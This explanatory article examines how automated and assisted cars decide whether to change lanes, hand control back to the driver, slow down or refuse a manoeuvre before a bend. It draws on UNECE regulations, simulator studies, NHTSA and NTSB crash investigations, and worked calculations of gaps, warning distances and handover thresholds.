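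The United Nations relaxes the gap rule for a Level 3 car making a minimal risk manoeuvre, because stopping in a fast lane may be more dangerous than changing lanes into a smaller gap. For a move towards a slower lane or the hard shoulder, the rule allows the calculation to assume that others will brake at 3.7 m/s² and that a gap of only half a second is enough. In the best case, where the car has signalled and moved sideways for long enough, the gap required in the example falls from 43 m to 23 m.

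These rules are still changing. According to *ALKS*, a page by the Dutch vehicle authority RDW, the original version of Regulation No 157 kept cars in one lane at up to 60 km/h, so the system was mainly a traffic-jam assistant. The current version allows lane changes and speeds up to 130 km/h. In June 2025, UNECE's vehicle forum adopted a supplement that limits ordinary lane changes to roads where the system can assess and handle the speed of an approaching vehicle.

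The rules for Level 2 systems are loosening. A first series of amendments to Regulation No 171 lets systems start manoeuvres themselves. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a second would extend this to roads other than motorways. At a UNECE working party in January 2026, Norway's representative said that these extensions might bring driver assistance too close to automated driving. China's representative asked whether there was evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough. The chair of the task force answered that each series added new uses and was not meant to correct safety deficiencies, which did not settle the question. The working party sent the draft on for a vote in June.

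### Fail-safe planning

The distance formula checks one vehicle at one moment. *Fail-safe planning* goes further by requiring a verified escape at every step of the manoeuvre.

*Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) describes the procedure. The planner computes a path in two parts. The first covers the intended manoeuvre until the next planning step, a fraction of a second away. The second leads from there to a safe state, such as standing still in a lane. The planner then computes each road user's *reachable set*, which is every place that road user could get to in the time available. If the path avoids all these sets, the car carries out the first part and plans again. If not, the planner adjusts the first part. If no adjusted path avoids the sets, the car follows the second part of the path verified one step earlier.

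Early in a lane change, the car can escape by straightening up and staying in the old lane. As it nears the line, it has to steer back instead. Once going back is no longer safe, the next step passes the check only if the car can finish the change and, if necessary, brake safely in the new lane. The point of no return is therefore the step at which the verified escape switches from the old lane to the new one. If neither lane offers an escape beyond that point, the car returns to the old lane while it can still do so safely.

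The system can therefore start towards a gap without verifying that it can complete the lane change, as long as it verifies that it can abort. Aborting is easier to verify because it may take a second or two, while the full lane change takes nearly four.

*Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) uses the same scheme and states the two assumptions behind its guarantee. The car must start in a state from which it can remain safe, and the calculated reachable sets must be exact or larger than the real ones. The second assumption is harder to meet because in practice the method limits the sets by assuming that other road users follow traffic rules. A driver who breaks those rules can be outside the calculated set and in the car's escape path.

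The title of Pek and Althoff's article *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, cited in *Comprehensive Reactive Safety* (2022), is suitably modest because it refers only to accidents the vehicle causes. A car with a lawful escape at every step may still be hit by someone driving unlawfully, and no planner can rule that out unless it keeps the car off the road.

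The car must also be able to follow the escape path. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024) includes a separate check that the planned path is within the vehicle's physical limits and complies with the traffic rules. Checking the physical limits matters for lane changes in a bend, where steering back may need more torque than the steering motor can supply.

### When caution closes every gap

The worst-case set of positions that another car could reach grows quickly with time. Suppose a car at 100 km/h could brake at 8 m/s² or accelerate at 3 m/s². After 2 s it could be anywhere in a 22 m stretch of road, and after 4 s anywhere in an 87 m stretch. Assuming that the driver will not accelerate shortens the second stretch to 63 m. A few vehicles with sets of that size can fill a lane, leaving no gap to enter.

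According to GlobalAutoRegs, Germany argued in a proposal, since superseded, that even the simpler formula in Regulation No 79 requires gaps that do not usually occur in some traffic. It wanted to let manufacturers use their own formula if they kept to the same safety principle.

A rough calculation supports the German complaint. In a lane carrying 1,800 vehicles an hour at 100 km/h, a vehicle passes every 2 s on average, leaving about 51 m of clear road between vehicles. Under the formula, a 4.5 m car travelling at the same speed needs 28 m behind it. If its designer also requires one second of clearance in front, the car needs 60 m in total and will refuse an average gap. Requiring only half a second reduces the total to 46 m, which fits. This small change in the assumed front clearance therefore determines whether the car can use an average gap, although real gaps vary and the stricter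 car would still find some large enough.

One approach is to accept a small, stated risk rather than guard against everything another vehicle could do. *Safe Motion Planning against Multimodal Distributions based on a Scenario Approach* (2021) samples the other vehicle's possible behaviour and plans a path that, with high confidence, keeps the risk within a chosen level. In one simulation, where the other vehicle could brake or accelerate, a basic version of the method slowed the car before changing lanes, while an improved version fitted it between the two possibilities. When the improved version found no lane change, for example because the car started too fast, it still kept the risk within the chosen level. However, that risk level is only as reliable as the predictions, because the plan does not account for behaviour missing from the samples.

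Planners without such checks can change lanes unsafely or fail to change lanes at all. In the simulations of *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (2024), several learned planners collided or left the drivable area during lane changes. Two rule-based planners that follow the centre of their lane avoided this but never reached the target lane. The most successful planner, which used a rule for judging gaps, reached it 52% of the time. Some of its collisions occurred because it wrongly predicted that vehicles behind would brake. The formula in Regulation No 79 also assumes that they will. The paper concludes that most leading planners cannot prepare for a gap by matching its speed, or abort when necessary.

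### Avride's lane changes

A US investigation includes crashes in which automated cars made lane changes they should have refused. Avride develops the driving system and runs some of its cars on Uber's ride-hailing service in Dallas. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), which opened the investigation on 6 May, covers 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin, and the regulator's staff watched video of every one. In some, the car changed lanes into the path of a vehicle close beside it, or directly into the vehicle. In others, it hit something in or partly blocking its own lane, so not all 16 were failures to refuse a lane change.

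The crashes damaged property and allegedly caused one minor injury. The Next Web reports that the injury happened when a car clipped the open door of a parked pickup. In another crash it describes, an Avride car turned into a van while changing lanes.

A crash in February 2026 shows how a gap can close after a lane change has begun. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, which reproduces Avride's account, describes an Avride car that began to move left in slow traffic. As it moved, a pickup in the left lane pulled alongside and mostly past it, and the two collided. The report gives a speed of 2 mph, slow enough that the car could have aborted the lane change at almost any point by stopping.

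The crashes happened even though every car had an operator in the driver's seat to supervise it. Avride filed NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026) on 19 August to recall the software on 223 vehicles. In it, the company explained that the system could make inaccurate sideways manoeuvres "with high confidence". A system that wrongly predicts it can finish a manoeuvre has no reason to decline it. Avride also reported that the operator might have too little warning to prevent a collision.

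The remedy consisted largely of three updates, released between January and March 2026, that limited the car's sideways manoeuvres, restricted which lanes it could enter, and stopped it from changing lanes when it identified a potential conflict. A further update warns the operator of a possible collision. NHTSA's letter acknowledging the recall, *ADS Software May Cause Unexpected Vehicle Movement* (2026), describes the affected software as versions older than the first January update. Either the car in the February crash was still running an older version, or the first update was not enough to prevent the crash.

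The case is good evidence that automated cars sometimes fail to refuse lane changes they should refuse, and that a trained supervisor may not catch the mistake. The failure rate is unknown because neither NHTSA nor Avride states how many lane changes the cars completed safely. Their incident counts also differ, with Avride reporting 21. Avride does not report how many lane changes the updated software declines, or how many of those the car could have finished.

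## How early the driver must be told

A correct forecast that the car will not get round the 250 m bend at 90 km/h is useful only if the driver has time to act on it. Most people can put their hands back on the wheel within three or four seconds, but they need much longer to steer steadily and understand the traffic. Much of the confusion about how early to warn the driver comes from mixing up these two times.

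### Takeover time, time budget and recovery

*Takeover time* runs from the takeover request until the driver resumes control, but researchers define that end point differently. Some use the moment the driver touches the wheel or pedals. Others use the first deliberate input, usually turning the steering wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10%. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) prefer the second definition in their review of 100 articles, *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, because drivers can put their hands on the wheel almost by reflex, before they understand the situation.

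The time budget is the time the driver has to take over before the system reaches its limit. If the budget is 7 s and the driver makes a first input after 3 s, 4 s remain. Liang and colleagues call this remainder the *takeover buffer* and argue that it should be small but positive. If the buffer is negative, the system reaches its limit before the driver's first input.

Takeover time doesn't include the period after the driver's first input, when they are steering but not yet steering well. *Transition to Manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014) reports a driving simulator study in which drivers took about 35 to 40 s to steer stably after the automation switched off. At 90 km/h, a car travels 875 to 1,000 m in that time. Drivers did better when the automation switched off at regular, predictable intervals than when it switched off because they had looked away from the road.

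On a winding road, a driver will rarely have a clear kilometre to recover before the next bend. A more modest aim is for the driver to be steering, looking ahead and aware of the bend before the car enters it.

### How long drivers take

The most widely used figures come from Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), who combined 129 studies in *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving*. Liang and colleagues report that the mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 s to 19.79 s and averaged 2.72 s. Drivers took over faster when the situation was urgent, when they had experienced a takeover before, and when the request included sound or vibration. They were slower when holding a device or doing something that required looking away from the road.

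Takeover times have been shorter in real cars. In 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, each manufacturer's mean was between 0.83 s and 3.10 s. But these vehicles were under test, so the people at the wheel were probably trained to watch for trouble. Their times are a poor guide to how quickly someone who has been reading for twenty minutes would take over.

Some drivers take many seconds longer than average to respond, so the average is the wrong number to design for, as with silent failures. If takeover times follow a lognormal distribution, a common shape for such data, with a mean of 2.72 s and a median of 2.4 s, about 15% of drivers would need more than 4 s to make a first input, 7% more than 5 s, 1.6% more than 7 s and 0.2% more than 10 s. The spread is an assumption, but with any similar curve, some drivers would still need more time than a budget well above the average allows.

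The calculation also wrongly assumes that drivers take the same time whatever the budget. Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013), in *Take Over!*, gave distracted drivers in a simulator either 5 s or 7 s before they reached an obstacle. Those with 5 s decided sooner but generally drove worse. Zhang and colleagues also found, across many studies, that longer budgets led to slower but better takeovers. A short takeover time can therefore be a sign that the driver was hurried, and a manufacturer that reports only response times leaves out how well drivers drove.

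### Budgets from four to seven seconds

Tanshi and Söffker (2024), in *A quantitative model of takeover request time budget for conditionally automated driving*, tested whether one time budget could suit different situations. In a simulator, 83 young drivers (average age 26) read or proofread on a touchscreen while the car drove itself. Each driver faced three takeovers. In one, the car was travelling at 130 km/h and a stationary car blocked the lane ahead. In another, the driver had to leave a motorway at 50 km/h. In the third, the car approached a rural junction at 80 km/h and the driver had to turn right with a cyclist and a pedestrian in the way.

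One group always had 7 s to take over. The other two had 5 or 6 s for their first takeover, depending on the situation, and 4 s for each later one, because earlier work had found that people respond faster after some practice. One of these two groups also saw an image on a head-up display showing where the hazard was.

A budget of 7 s suited two of the three situations. For bends, the researchers' method of setting the shorter budgets is more useful than the 7 s figure. They took the average takeover time from their previous experiment, 3 or 4 s, and added 1 or 2 s for the driver to complete the manoeuvre. Takeover time alone is too short because a driver who has just touched the brake still has to avoid the stationary car.

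None of the three situations was a bend, and the extra 1 or 2 s was an assumption. The drivers with shorter budgets had less time when they had more practice, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effects of time and practice. It also does not show how much time a 70-year-old would need. It does make a universal figure look unlikely, and Tanshi and Söffker propose a formula that accounts for the situation, the driver's experience and how quickly that driver responds.

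### Control returned at the entrance to a curve

An American experiment from the 1990s resembles the problem of the 250 m bend much more closely. The US government was then studying automated highways, on which computers would drive cars in tightly spaced strings in a reserved lane. The Federal Highway Administration's *The Driver's Response to an Automated Highway System with Reduced Capability* (1996) describes what happened when the automation stopped performing some of its functions just before a curve.

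Sixty people, half aged 25 to 34 and half 65 or older, used a moving-base simulator at the University of Iowa. Each made four runs in the middle car of a string of three, at 80 or 95 mph (129 or 153 km/h). The gap to the car in front was between 2 m and 11 m. Twenty seconds before the affected stretch, the system announced that it would soon lose a function. A final command with a countdown followed 3 s before the loss. One third of the drivers then had to steer, one third had to control the speed, and the rest had to do both.

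The automation disengaged 31 m before the curve, less than a second away at either speed. The curve turned left for 735 m with a radius of 915 m. (The abstract gives 735 m as the radius, but the description of the method makes clear that this was the length.) It was gentler than the example bend, needing about 2.0 m/s² of lateral acceleration at the higher speed. The tilt of the road provided a third of that.

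Drivers still drifted towards the outside of the curve. The researchers measured this drift by fitting a straight line to each car's position in its lane and calculating how far the line moved sideways over the length of the curve.

| Who controlled the car in the curve | Average sideways drift | Average position at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Automation steered, driver controlled speed | 0.16 m towards the inside | 0.37 m inside the centre |
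| Driver steered, automation controlled speed | 0.66 m towards the outside | 0.56 m outside the centre |
| Driver did both | 0.77 m towards the outside | 0.85 m outside the centre |

The car was 1.68 m wide and the lane 3.66 m, and the drivers who did both had on average only 0.14 m left between the car and the lane marking. They also typically wandered about 0.25 m to either side of the fitted line, so many cars probably had their outer wheels over the marking at some point. The drivers themselves thought they had done rather well, giving an average mark of 71 on a scale that ran to 103 for how successfully they had filled in for the system.

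The experiment does not prove that control changed hands too close to the curve. Nobody drove the curve without automation beforehand, so we don't know how far these drivers would have drifted anyway. The researchers attributed the drift to the unfamiliar speed, and among drivers who only steered, it did increase with speed, from about 0.5 m at 80 mph to about 0.8 m at 95 mph. But speed cannot be the whole explanation, because drivers who controlled both steering and speed slowed down, the older ones to about 105 km/h (65 mph), and drifted slightly further.

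Another comparison gives some evidence that the place of handover did not cause the drift. Half of the drivers could take over at any time after the 20 s announcement, while the other half had to wait for the final command. Being free to take over early made no significant difference to the drift, though it went with somewhat steadier steering in most conditions. This test is weak, however, because 11 of the 30 drivers who could take over early waited for the final command in at least one run. Seven of those 11 were in the older group, and they waited in 21 of their 28 runs.

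The experiment does show that drivers can take a bend badly even after a long warning. The warning was twenty seconds, twice what most proposals allow. Drivers who waited for the command had all of that time to look up and prepare, but less than a second of steering before they had to turn. Under a specification that gives only the length of the warning, this would count as generous. The specification should also state the last point at which control may change hands, far enough before the bend for the driver to feel how the car responds on a straight road.

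The Federal Highway Administration was more cautious. It recommended that drivers who take over before a curve at such speeds slow down instead of trying to keep pace, and that training warn them about running wide.

### From seconds to metres

The warning distance is the warning time multiplied by the car's speed. At 90 km/h the car covers 25 m every second, so a 10 s warning has to start 250 m before the bend.

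| Warning time | At 60 km/h | At 90 km/h | At 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 s | 67 m | 100 m | 144 m |
| 7 s | 117 m | 175 m | 253 m |
| 10 s | 167 m | 250 m | 361 m |
| 20 s | 333 m | 500 m | 722 m |

These distances assume that the driver may take over as late as the start of the bend. If the driver has to take over at least 5 s before the bend and may need 7 s to respond, the request has to come at least 12 s (300 m) before the bend.

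A camera on a winding road cannot see that far. If it can detect lane markings up to 80 m ahead, it gives 3.2 s of warning at 90 km/h, little more than the average takeover time. The car would have to slow to 29 km/h for 80 m to give 10 s of warning.

A better camera would help less than one might expect, because the road itself gets in the way. Suppose the car is going round one bend and the next lies beyond it. If a hedge runs along the inside of the first bend at a distance m from the car's path, the line of sight along the road is roughly

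S ≈ √(8 · R · m)

On a bend with a radius of 250 m and a hedge 5 m away on the inside, the camera can see 100 m along the road, which the vehicle covers in 4 s at 90 km/h. To see 250 m, the camera would need about 31 m of open ground on the inside of the bend. A crest limits the view in a similar way.

A map can show the second bend while the first still hides it from the car's sensors, so the system can choose when to call the driver. A 10 m error in the car's position changes a 10 s warning by only 0.4 s. The map also shows the road leading up to the bend. If the only straight stretch ends 400 m before the bend, the system can call the driver early enough for them to take over on the straight.

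Where difficult bends are close together, as on the CV-50 near Valencia, the warning for one bend may come while the car is in another. Handing control to the driver once, before the first bend, would make more sense than repeatedly passing it back and forth.

A map cannot show anything that appeared after it was drawn. In March 2025, for example, three students died in the Chinese province of Anhui when a Xiaomi SU7 crashed at roadworks that had closed its lane. The car was using a driver-assistance function at 116 km/h as it approached. According to the log Xiaomi published a few days later, the car warned of an obstacle and began to slow down at 22:44:24, and the driver was steering and braking by 22:44:25. The car hit a concrete barrier between 22:44:26 and 22:44:28, and its last recorded speed was about 97 km/h.

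On these figures the driver responded in about one second, faster than most people in experiments, and had roughly two to four seconds in all. The log comes from the manufacturer and records only whole seconds, so these times are approximate. It also does not show how far away the camera could have detected the roadworks. But a fast response to a late warning was not enough, and a 10 s warning at that speed would have had to come 320 m before the barrier.

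### The ten-second rule

Under Regulation No 157, the Level 3 rule, if the driver does not respond to a takeover request, the system must wait at least 10 s from the start of the request before beginning its minimal risk manoeuvre. Until then it must keep driving, although it may slow down, and it must make the request more insistent after 4 s at the latest. This minimum wait does not guarantee the driver 10 s of notice before every hazard.

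The main exception is a severe failure of the system or the car, when the minimal risk manoeuvre may start at once. The car may then be unable to meet the regulation's other requirements, but it must still try to return control safely. If a collision is imminent, the system has to brake or steer to avoid it, whether or not a takeover request is active.

How much notice the driver gets depends on whether the event is known in advance. For a planned event, such as the motorway exit on the car's route, the request must come early enough for the car to stop before that point even if the driver never responds. For an unplanned one, such as roadworks or missing lane markings, the system must make the request as soon as it detects the problem, which could be 10 s or 2 s before the car reaches it.

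The difference is large for a bend. If a system identified from its map that it could not take the bend at 90 km/h, and treated this as a planned event, it would travel 250 m during the ten-second wait. Braking to a stop at 4 m/s², the most the regulation normally intends for a minimal risk manoeuvre, would take another 78 m, so the request would have to come about 330 m before the bend. A system that first detected the same bend by camera at 80 m would comply by making its request there, 3.2 s before the bend. The rule therefore gives drivers the most protection from hazards that manufacturers have mapped.

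Regulation No 157 covers only roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between the two directions of traffic, so the bend in this calculation would have to be on something like a motorway slip road. On an ordinary rural road, the car would probably be using driver assistance, and the ten-second rule does not apply to driver assistance.

### When a warning comes too early

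Liang and colleagues cite several studies in which giving drivers more time to take over improved safety only up to a point, since drivers can use only so much of it. Very early requests can also do harm, because a driver who looks up and sees nothing wrong may take the request for a false alarm and ignore it.

Tanshi and Söffker describe an earlier trial in which this may have happened. Drivers had 8 s to deal with a stationary car or a motorway exit at 70 to 80 km/h, and they delayed responding because the situation was simple and they had plenty of time. The researchers therefore shortened this to 7 s in their later work.

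A winding road makes the problem worse. A hedge that blocks the camera's view of the next bend can block the driver's view too. A driver asked to take over 250 m before the bend may see nothing unusual for 150 m, until the bend comes into view with 4 s left. By then the driver may have gone back to a phone, or taken the wheel and returned control to the car.

The obvious remedy is to give the reason, for example with a spoken message that there is a sharp bend ahead, but explanations take time to absorb. Tanshi and Söffker found that hazard images increased takeover time, and they conclude that the time budget should include the time needed to take in such information. Two or three spoken words seem better than a diagram for a driver who should be looking at the road.

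A driver who waits to take over also loses much of the benefit of an early request. If the system keeps steering until the driver acts, then with a 10 s budget the driver can take over anywhere from 250 m before the bend to its entrance.

### Staged warnings and continuous displays

Staged warnings are meant to give drivers the benefit of early notice without relying on them to act on it at once. The driver is first told that a handover is coming, then given a more urgent signal to act. The Iowa experiment used this arrangement, with timings of 20 s and 3 s, and Regulation No 157 requires a version of it, with escalation after 4 s.

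The behaviour of the Iowa drivers suggests that the last signal has to leave enough time by itself, because some people will wait for it before they act. Three seconds is not enough. For the 250 m bend at 90 km/h, a sensible sequence might be an announcement at 500 m, a takeover request at 250 m and a stronger alarm at 150 m, where 6 s remain. These distances are only an illustration. The Iowa study did not compare staged warnings with single ones, so it cannot show that the announcement helped.

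A display can also inform drivers continuously instead of warning them once. In *Human Automation Coordination*, a master's thesis at the University of Toronto, Hopkins (2019) compared two ways of preparing drivers for an automation failure in a simulator. Drivers received either a simple takeover request 6 s beforehand or a display that showed throughout the drive how reliable the automation currently was. Some drives had neither. Some failures were predictable from cues outside the car, and others had no such cues.

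Drivers took over better with either display than with none. When the failure was predictable, they appeared to take over sooner and more smoothly with the reliability display than with the 6 s request. They put their hands on the wheel sooner and understood the situation better in predictable failures than in unpredictable ones. A failure at a sharp bend is predictable once the driver can see the bend, so these results are encouraging evidence for a display whose reading falls as the steering margin shrinks.

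Hopkins's comparison of the two displays is cautiously worded and comes from one simulator experiment. A display must also be accurate, and the lane displays that Yang and colleagues studied often were not. A reassuring display is worse than none if it leads the driver to look away. Drivers have to look at a display to learn anything from it, so it is a plausible aid at Level 2, where they should be watching anyway. At Level 3, it could supplement a takeover request that uses sound or vibration but could not replace it.

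### Whether anyone is ready

Every figure so far assumes a driver who is awake, sober and able to respond. In March 2026, the US National Transportation Safety Board published its findings on two crashes in which that assumption failed. Both involved a 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise, a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on mapped motorways. According to the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), one car hit a stationary vehicle in San Antonio at about 75 mph in February 2024, killing its driver. A week later, the other hit two stationary vehicles in Philadelphia at about 72 mph, killing their drivers. Neither the Ford drivers nor their cars braked or steered before impact.

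BlueCruise never asked either driver to take over, so we cannot tell from the crashes whether 5 s or 10 s of warning would have been enough. They do provide evidence about what a driver may be doing when a request arrives, and about whether the car can detect it.

BlueCruise tracks the driver's eyes with a camera on the steering column and issues an alert if the driver looks away from the road for 5 s without a break. A glance at the road of only 0.2 s resets the timer, so a driver could in principle keep looking away for just under 5 s and glancing back for 0.2 s. The driver's eyes would then be off the road 96% of the time without triggering an alert.

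In the last 5 s before the crash, the San Antonio driver looked mainly at the car's central screen, where he was following directions to a charging station. He glanced at the road three times, for at most 0.4 s in total. The monitor rated him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence, and gave no alert.

Earlier in the same journey, the dashboard twice displayed an instruction to hold the wheel as BlueCruise changed from hands-free to hands-on operation. The driver did so within 2 s both times. He could respond to an alert, at least by gripping the wheel, but he received none in the seconds before the crash. The car was also unlikely to brake for him. Ford had designed the cruise control not to slow down, at speeds above 65 mph, for vehicles that its sensors had only ever detected as stationary, because it might otherwise brake for signs and bridges. The owner's manual did not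 mention this limit.

In Philadelphia, the driver had been drinking and was probably using her phone. The NTSB found that the monitor could not distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone in the same direction. The NTSB blamed both crashes mainly on the drivers, who had come to rely too much on the automation. It also recommended that Ford make its monitors add up short distractions over a longer period and recognise when drivers are looking at an object between them and the road.

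Level 3 systems have a different form of the same problem, because their drivers are allowed to look away. Regulation No 157 requires these systems to check that the driver is available, using signs such as blinking, head movements and use of the controls. These signs can show that somebody is awake in the seat, but they give little indication of whether that person would need 2 s or 8 s to take over.

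A monitor that kept a longer record could help set the time budget. At 90 km/h, a request 175 m before the bend may be early enough for a driver who has watched the road for most of the past half minute, but the request should come sooner if the driver has looked up for only 0.4 s of the last 5 s. For someone as impaired as the Philadelphia driver may have been, no warning is long enough, and the car must be able to slow down or stop without help.

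## Refuse, slow down or stop: the costs of each

When a car predicts that it will run wide in the bend ahead, it can carry on, slow down until the bend is within its limits, hand over to the driver, or stop. The table compares these four options for a car that approaches the 250 m bend at 90 km/h and whose system can supply 1.3 m/s² of lateral acceleration.

| Choice | Room needed before the bend | Main cost |
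|---|---|---|
| Carry on at 90 km/h | None | The car leaves its lane in about 1.2 s unless the driver corrects it |
| Brake at 1.5 m/s² to 58 km/h | 122 m | A short delay and a smaller gap to the car behind |
| Hand over with 10 s of warning | 250 m | An interruption, and a driver who may not be ready |
| Brake at 1.5 m/s² to a stop | 208 m | A stationary car in a live lane |

### Slowing until the bend is possible

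Braking gently, at 1.5 m/s², from 90 to 66 km/h takes about 4.4 s and 96 m. A ten-second handover at 90 km/h takes 250 m, so the car can still slow down in time long after it is too late to give the driver proper notice.

However, 66 km/h leaves this system with no steering margin. If the error in the mapped radius has a standard deviation of 25 m, as in the earlier example, the car would run wide about half the time. Slowing to 58 km/h takes 122 m and 6 s, and raises the chance of completing the bend to about 98%.

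Slowing also works better when the car detects a bend late. Suppose the map is missing and the camera first detects the bend 60 m away. The car can still slow to 58 km/h by braking at 3 m/s², which is firm but ordinary. A driver asked to take over at the same point would have 2.4 s before the bend.

Slowing adds only about 6.5 s to the journey if the bend is 200 m long and the car speeds up again as gently as it braked. On the CV-50 near Valencia, where the BMW could not take four or five of the 11 curves at 90 km/h, a similar delay at each of those curves would add about half a minute to a drive of under four minutes. Some drivers would find that irritating, but it is hardly a safety problem.

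When the limit does not depend on speed, as with worn lane markings or the BMW's unexplained failures on the tightest curves, slowing does little and the driver has to take over.

### The car behind

A driver following the car may know that the bend is easy at 90 km/h and not expect the car to brake. Suppose this driver takes 1.5 s to react and then brakes as hard as the car in front. The gap shrinks by the drop in speed multiplied by the delay. Slowing from 90 to 58 km/h is a drop of 8.9 m/s, so the gap shrinks by 13 m. A driver who was one second behind, at 25 m, still has 12 m left, but a driver who was 10 m behind has to brake harder than the car in front to avoid hitting it.

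Braking more gently does not change the 13 m, but it gives an inattentive driver longer to look up. A driver 25 m behind who did not react would hit the car after 5.8 s if it braked at 1.5 m/s², and after 3.9 s at 4 m/s². A car with rear sensors could therefore start slowing earlier and more gently when another vehicle is close behind. Slowing by less also helps, since slowing only to 80 km/h shortens the gap by about 4 m.

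Complaints about *phantom braking*, in which a car brakes for an obstacle that isn't there, provide some evidence about how dangerous unexpected slowing is. According to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026), NHTSA had 300 reports of unexpected deceleration in Tesla's Model 3 and Model Y when it opened its investigation. Tesla released software updates in early 2022, and reports fell to 45 in 2024 and 19 in 2025. NHTSA closed the case in July 2026, citing a low demonstrated hazard. It found that the cars had kept their lane position and that the gap to the vehicle behind had not shrunk enough to cause a collision.

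This is mildly reassuring about slowing for bends, but the figures count complaints and don't measure how often the cars braked or how closely anyone was following. The news site Electrek also says it has published footage of phantom braking that set off an eight-car pile-up. Planned braking before a bend should be safer than phantom braking, because the car can start early and the driver behind can see the curve.

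### Slowing while the driver takes over

A car can slow down while handing over control. In the University of Tsukuba doctoral thesis *Improving Driver Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Yao (2021) tested what happens when a car starts braking by itself as it issues a takeover request.

Sixteen drivers aged 21 to 34 played Tetris on a tablet while a simulated car drove at 80 km/h. A beep then signalled that they had 7 s to take over before the car reached fog, a motorway exit or a closed lane. Each driver faced all three situations twice, once with the car at constant speed and once with it slowing at 1.11 m/s² from the beep onward.

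The slowing had no significant effect on how quickly drivers took over, but they braked less afterwards and had more time left when they took control. The extra time comes largely from the slowing itself. At a constant 80 km/h, a driver who takes over after 3 s has 4 s left before reaching the hazard. If the car has been slowing for those 3 s, the driver has 5 s left at the car's new speed. If nobody took over and the car kept braking, it would reach the hazard after 9 s at 44 km/h, instead of after 7 s at 80 km/h.

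Yao found that slowing improved steering only at the closed lane, where peak lateral acceleration was about 0.7 m/s² lower on average. At the motorway exit, the situation most like a bend, results varied so much between drivers that the experiment could not have detected a difference of that size. It therefore does not show whether slowing helps people steer round a curve.

Many participants also said they had not noticed the braking, which the simulator could not make them feel. In a real car, the deceleration might alert distracted drivers before they registered the beep, but it might equally startle them into steering too sharply.

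When the system can take a bend at a lower speed, combining a takeover request with braking looks worthwhile on the arithmetic alone. The car could request a takeover 250 m before the bend and start braking at 122 m if the driver had not responded. The driver would have 5 s before braking began and 11 s before the bend. If nobody took over, the system would take the bend at 58 km/h.

### A threshold for handing over

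Where slowing cannot help, the car has to weigh the risk of carrying on against the cost of bothering the driver. The simplest rule is to hand over when

p × H_failure > H_handover

Here p is the forecast probability that the system will fail in the bend, H_failure is the average harm of such a failure, and H_handover is the average harm of an early handover. Most failures end without a crash and a few end very badly, and H_failure averages over both. H_handover includes annoyance, distraction and the occasional mistake by a driver who takes over.

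If a mid-bend failure does 50 times as much harm as an early handover, the car should hand over whenever the probability of that failure, p, is greater than 1/50, or 2%.

In the earlier forecasting example, the system could supply about 3 m/s² of lateral acceleration. It had a 12% chance of failing in the bend of 250 m radius at 90 km/h, once the software allowed for errors in both the radius and the acceleration limit. If an early handover counts as 1 unit of harm and a failure as 50, carrying on at that speed has an expected harm of 0.12 × 50, or 6 units, so the car should hand over. At 85 km/h the chance of failure is 3% and the expected harm is 1.5 units, so handing over is still slightly better. At 80 km/h the chance of failure is 0.4% and the expected harm is 0.2 units, so the car should keep driving.

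Slowing from 90 to 80 km/h takes 44 m and less than 2 s. It is the best of the three options if slowing itself does less than 0.8 units of harm, because adding the 0.2 units of expected harm that remain still gives less than the 1 unit from a handover. If slowing does a tenth as much harm as a handover and removes nearly all of the risk, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of failure exceeds about 0.2%, a much lower threshold than for a handover.

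The ratio of 50 to 1 is only an illustration, but another experiment by Yao supports treating a sudden failure as worse than a handover with notice. Drivers reacted faster when the automation switched off at the moment of the request than when it kept driving for a while, but they steered more sharply. How much worse a sudden failure is depends on what the car might hit.

### What the threshold leaves out

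The rule assumes drivers are safe once they take over, but drivers also run wide, as many did in the Iowa simulator. If 1% of early handovers end in a failure as harmful as the system's own, the harm of a handover rises from 1 unit to 1.5, and the threshold rises from 2% to 3%.

The harm of a failure also varies from bend to bend. Beside a wide, empty shoulder, a ratio of 10 to 1 might be reasonable, giving a threshold of 10%. With a lorry coming the other way, the ratio might be 500 to 1 and the threshold 0.2%. Level 3 cars need a lower threshold than Level 2 cars for the same bend, because a driver who is reading will correct a failure later than one who is watching the road.

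The driver puts up with the interruptions, but a failure may harm someone in an oncoming car. A manufacturer that sets the ratio according to what its customers will tolerate does not account for the risk to that person.

In *Maintaining driver attentiveness in shared-control autonomous driving*, Calinescu, Alasmari and Gleirscher (2021) describe a controller for Level 3 and Level 4 cars that can sound alerts or reduce speed when the driver's attention lapses, before a takeover becomes necessary. They score each version of the controller separately on nuisance to the driver, progress with the journey and risk, then look for versions that cannot improve on one score without doing worse on another.

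With only three levels of attentiveness, two alerts and two speeds, there are more than 10¹⁴ possible controllers, so Calinescu and colleagues use a search program to find the good ones. Somebody still has to choose among them, but that choice is easier to examine when it is stated as, say, ten more alerts an hour for a given reduction in risk than when it is implicit in a ratio.

The rule's most serious omission is the effect of repeated handovers. It is applied to each bend separately, so it assigns the same harm to a driver's first handover as to the hundredth, although by the hundredth the driver may have stopped paying attention to handover requests.

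### Why most refusals would be needless

Failures are rare on most roads, so even a good predictor is wrong most of the time when it refuses. Suppose the system cannot finish 1 bend in 1,000, and a predictor catches 95% of those bends but wrongly refuses 2% of the bends the system could have finished. Over 100,000 bends, the predictor would correctly refuse 95, miss 5 and wrongly refuse 1,998.

| | Bends the system cannot finish | Bends it can finish |
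|---|---|---|
| Car refuses | 95 | 1,998 |
| Car attempts | 5 | 97,902 |

The car refuses 2,093 bends, but it could have completed 1,998 of them, or about 95%. This *base-rate problem* arises because bends the system can complete are so much more common that the 2% it refuses far outnumber the 95% it refuses of those it can't complete.

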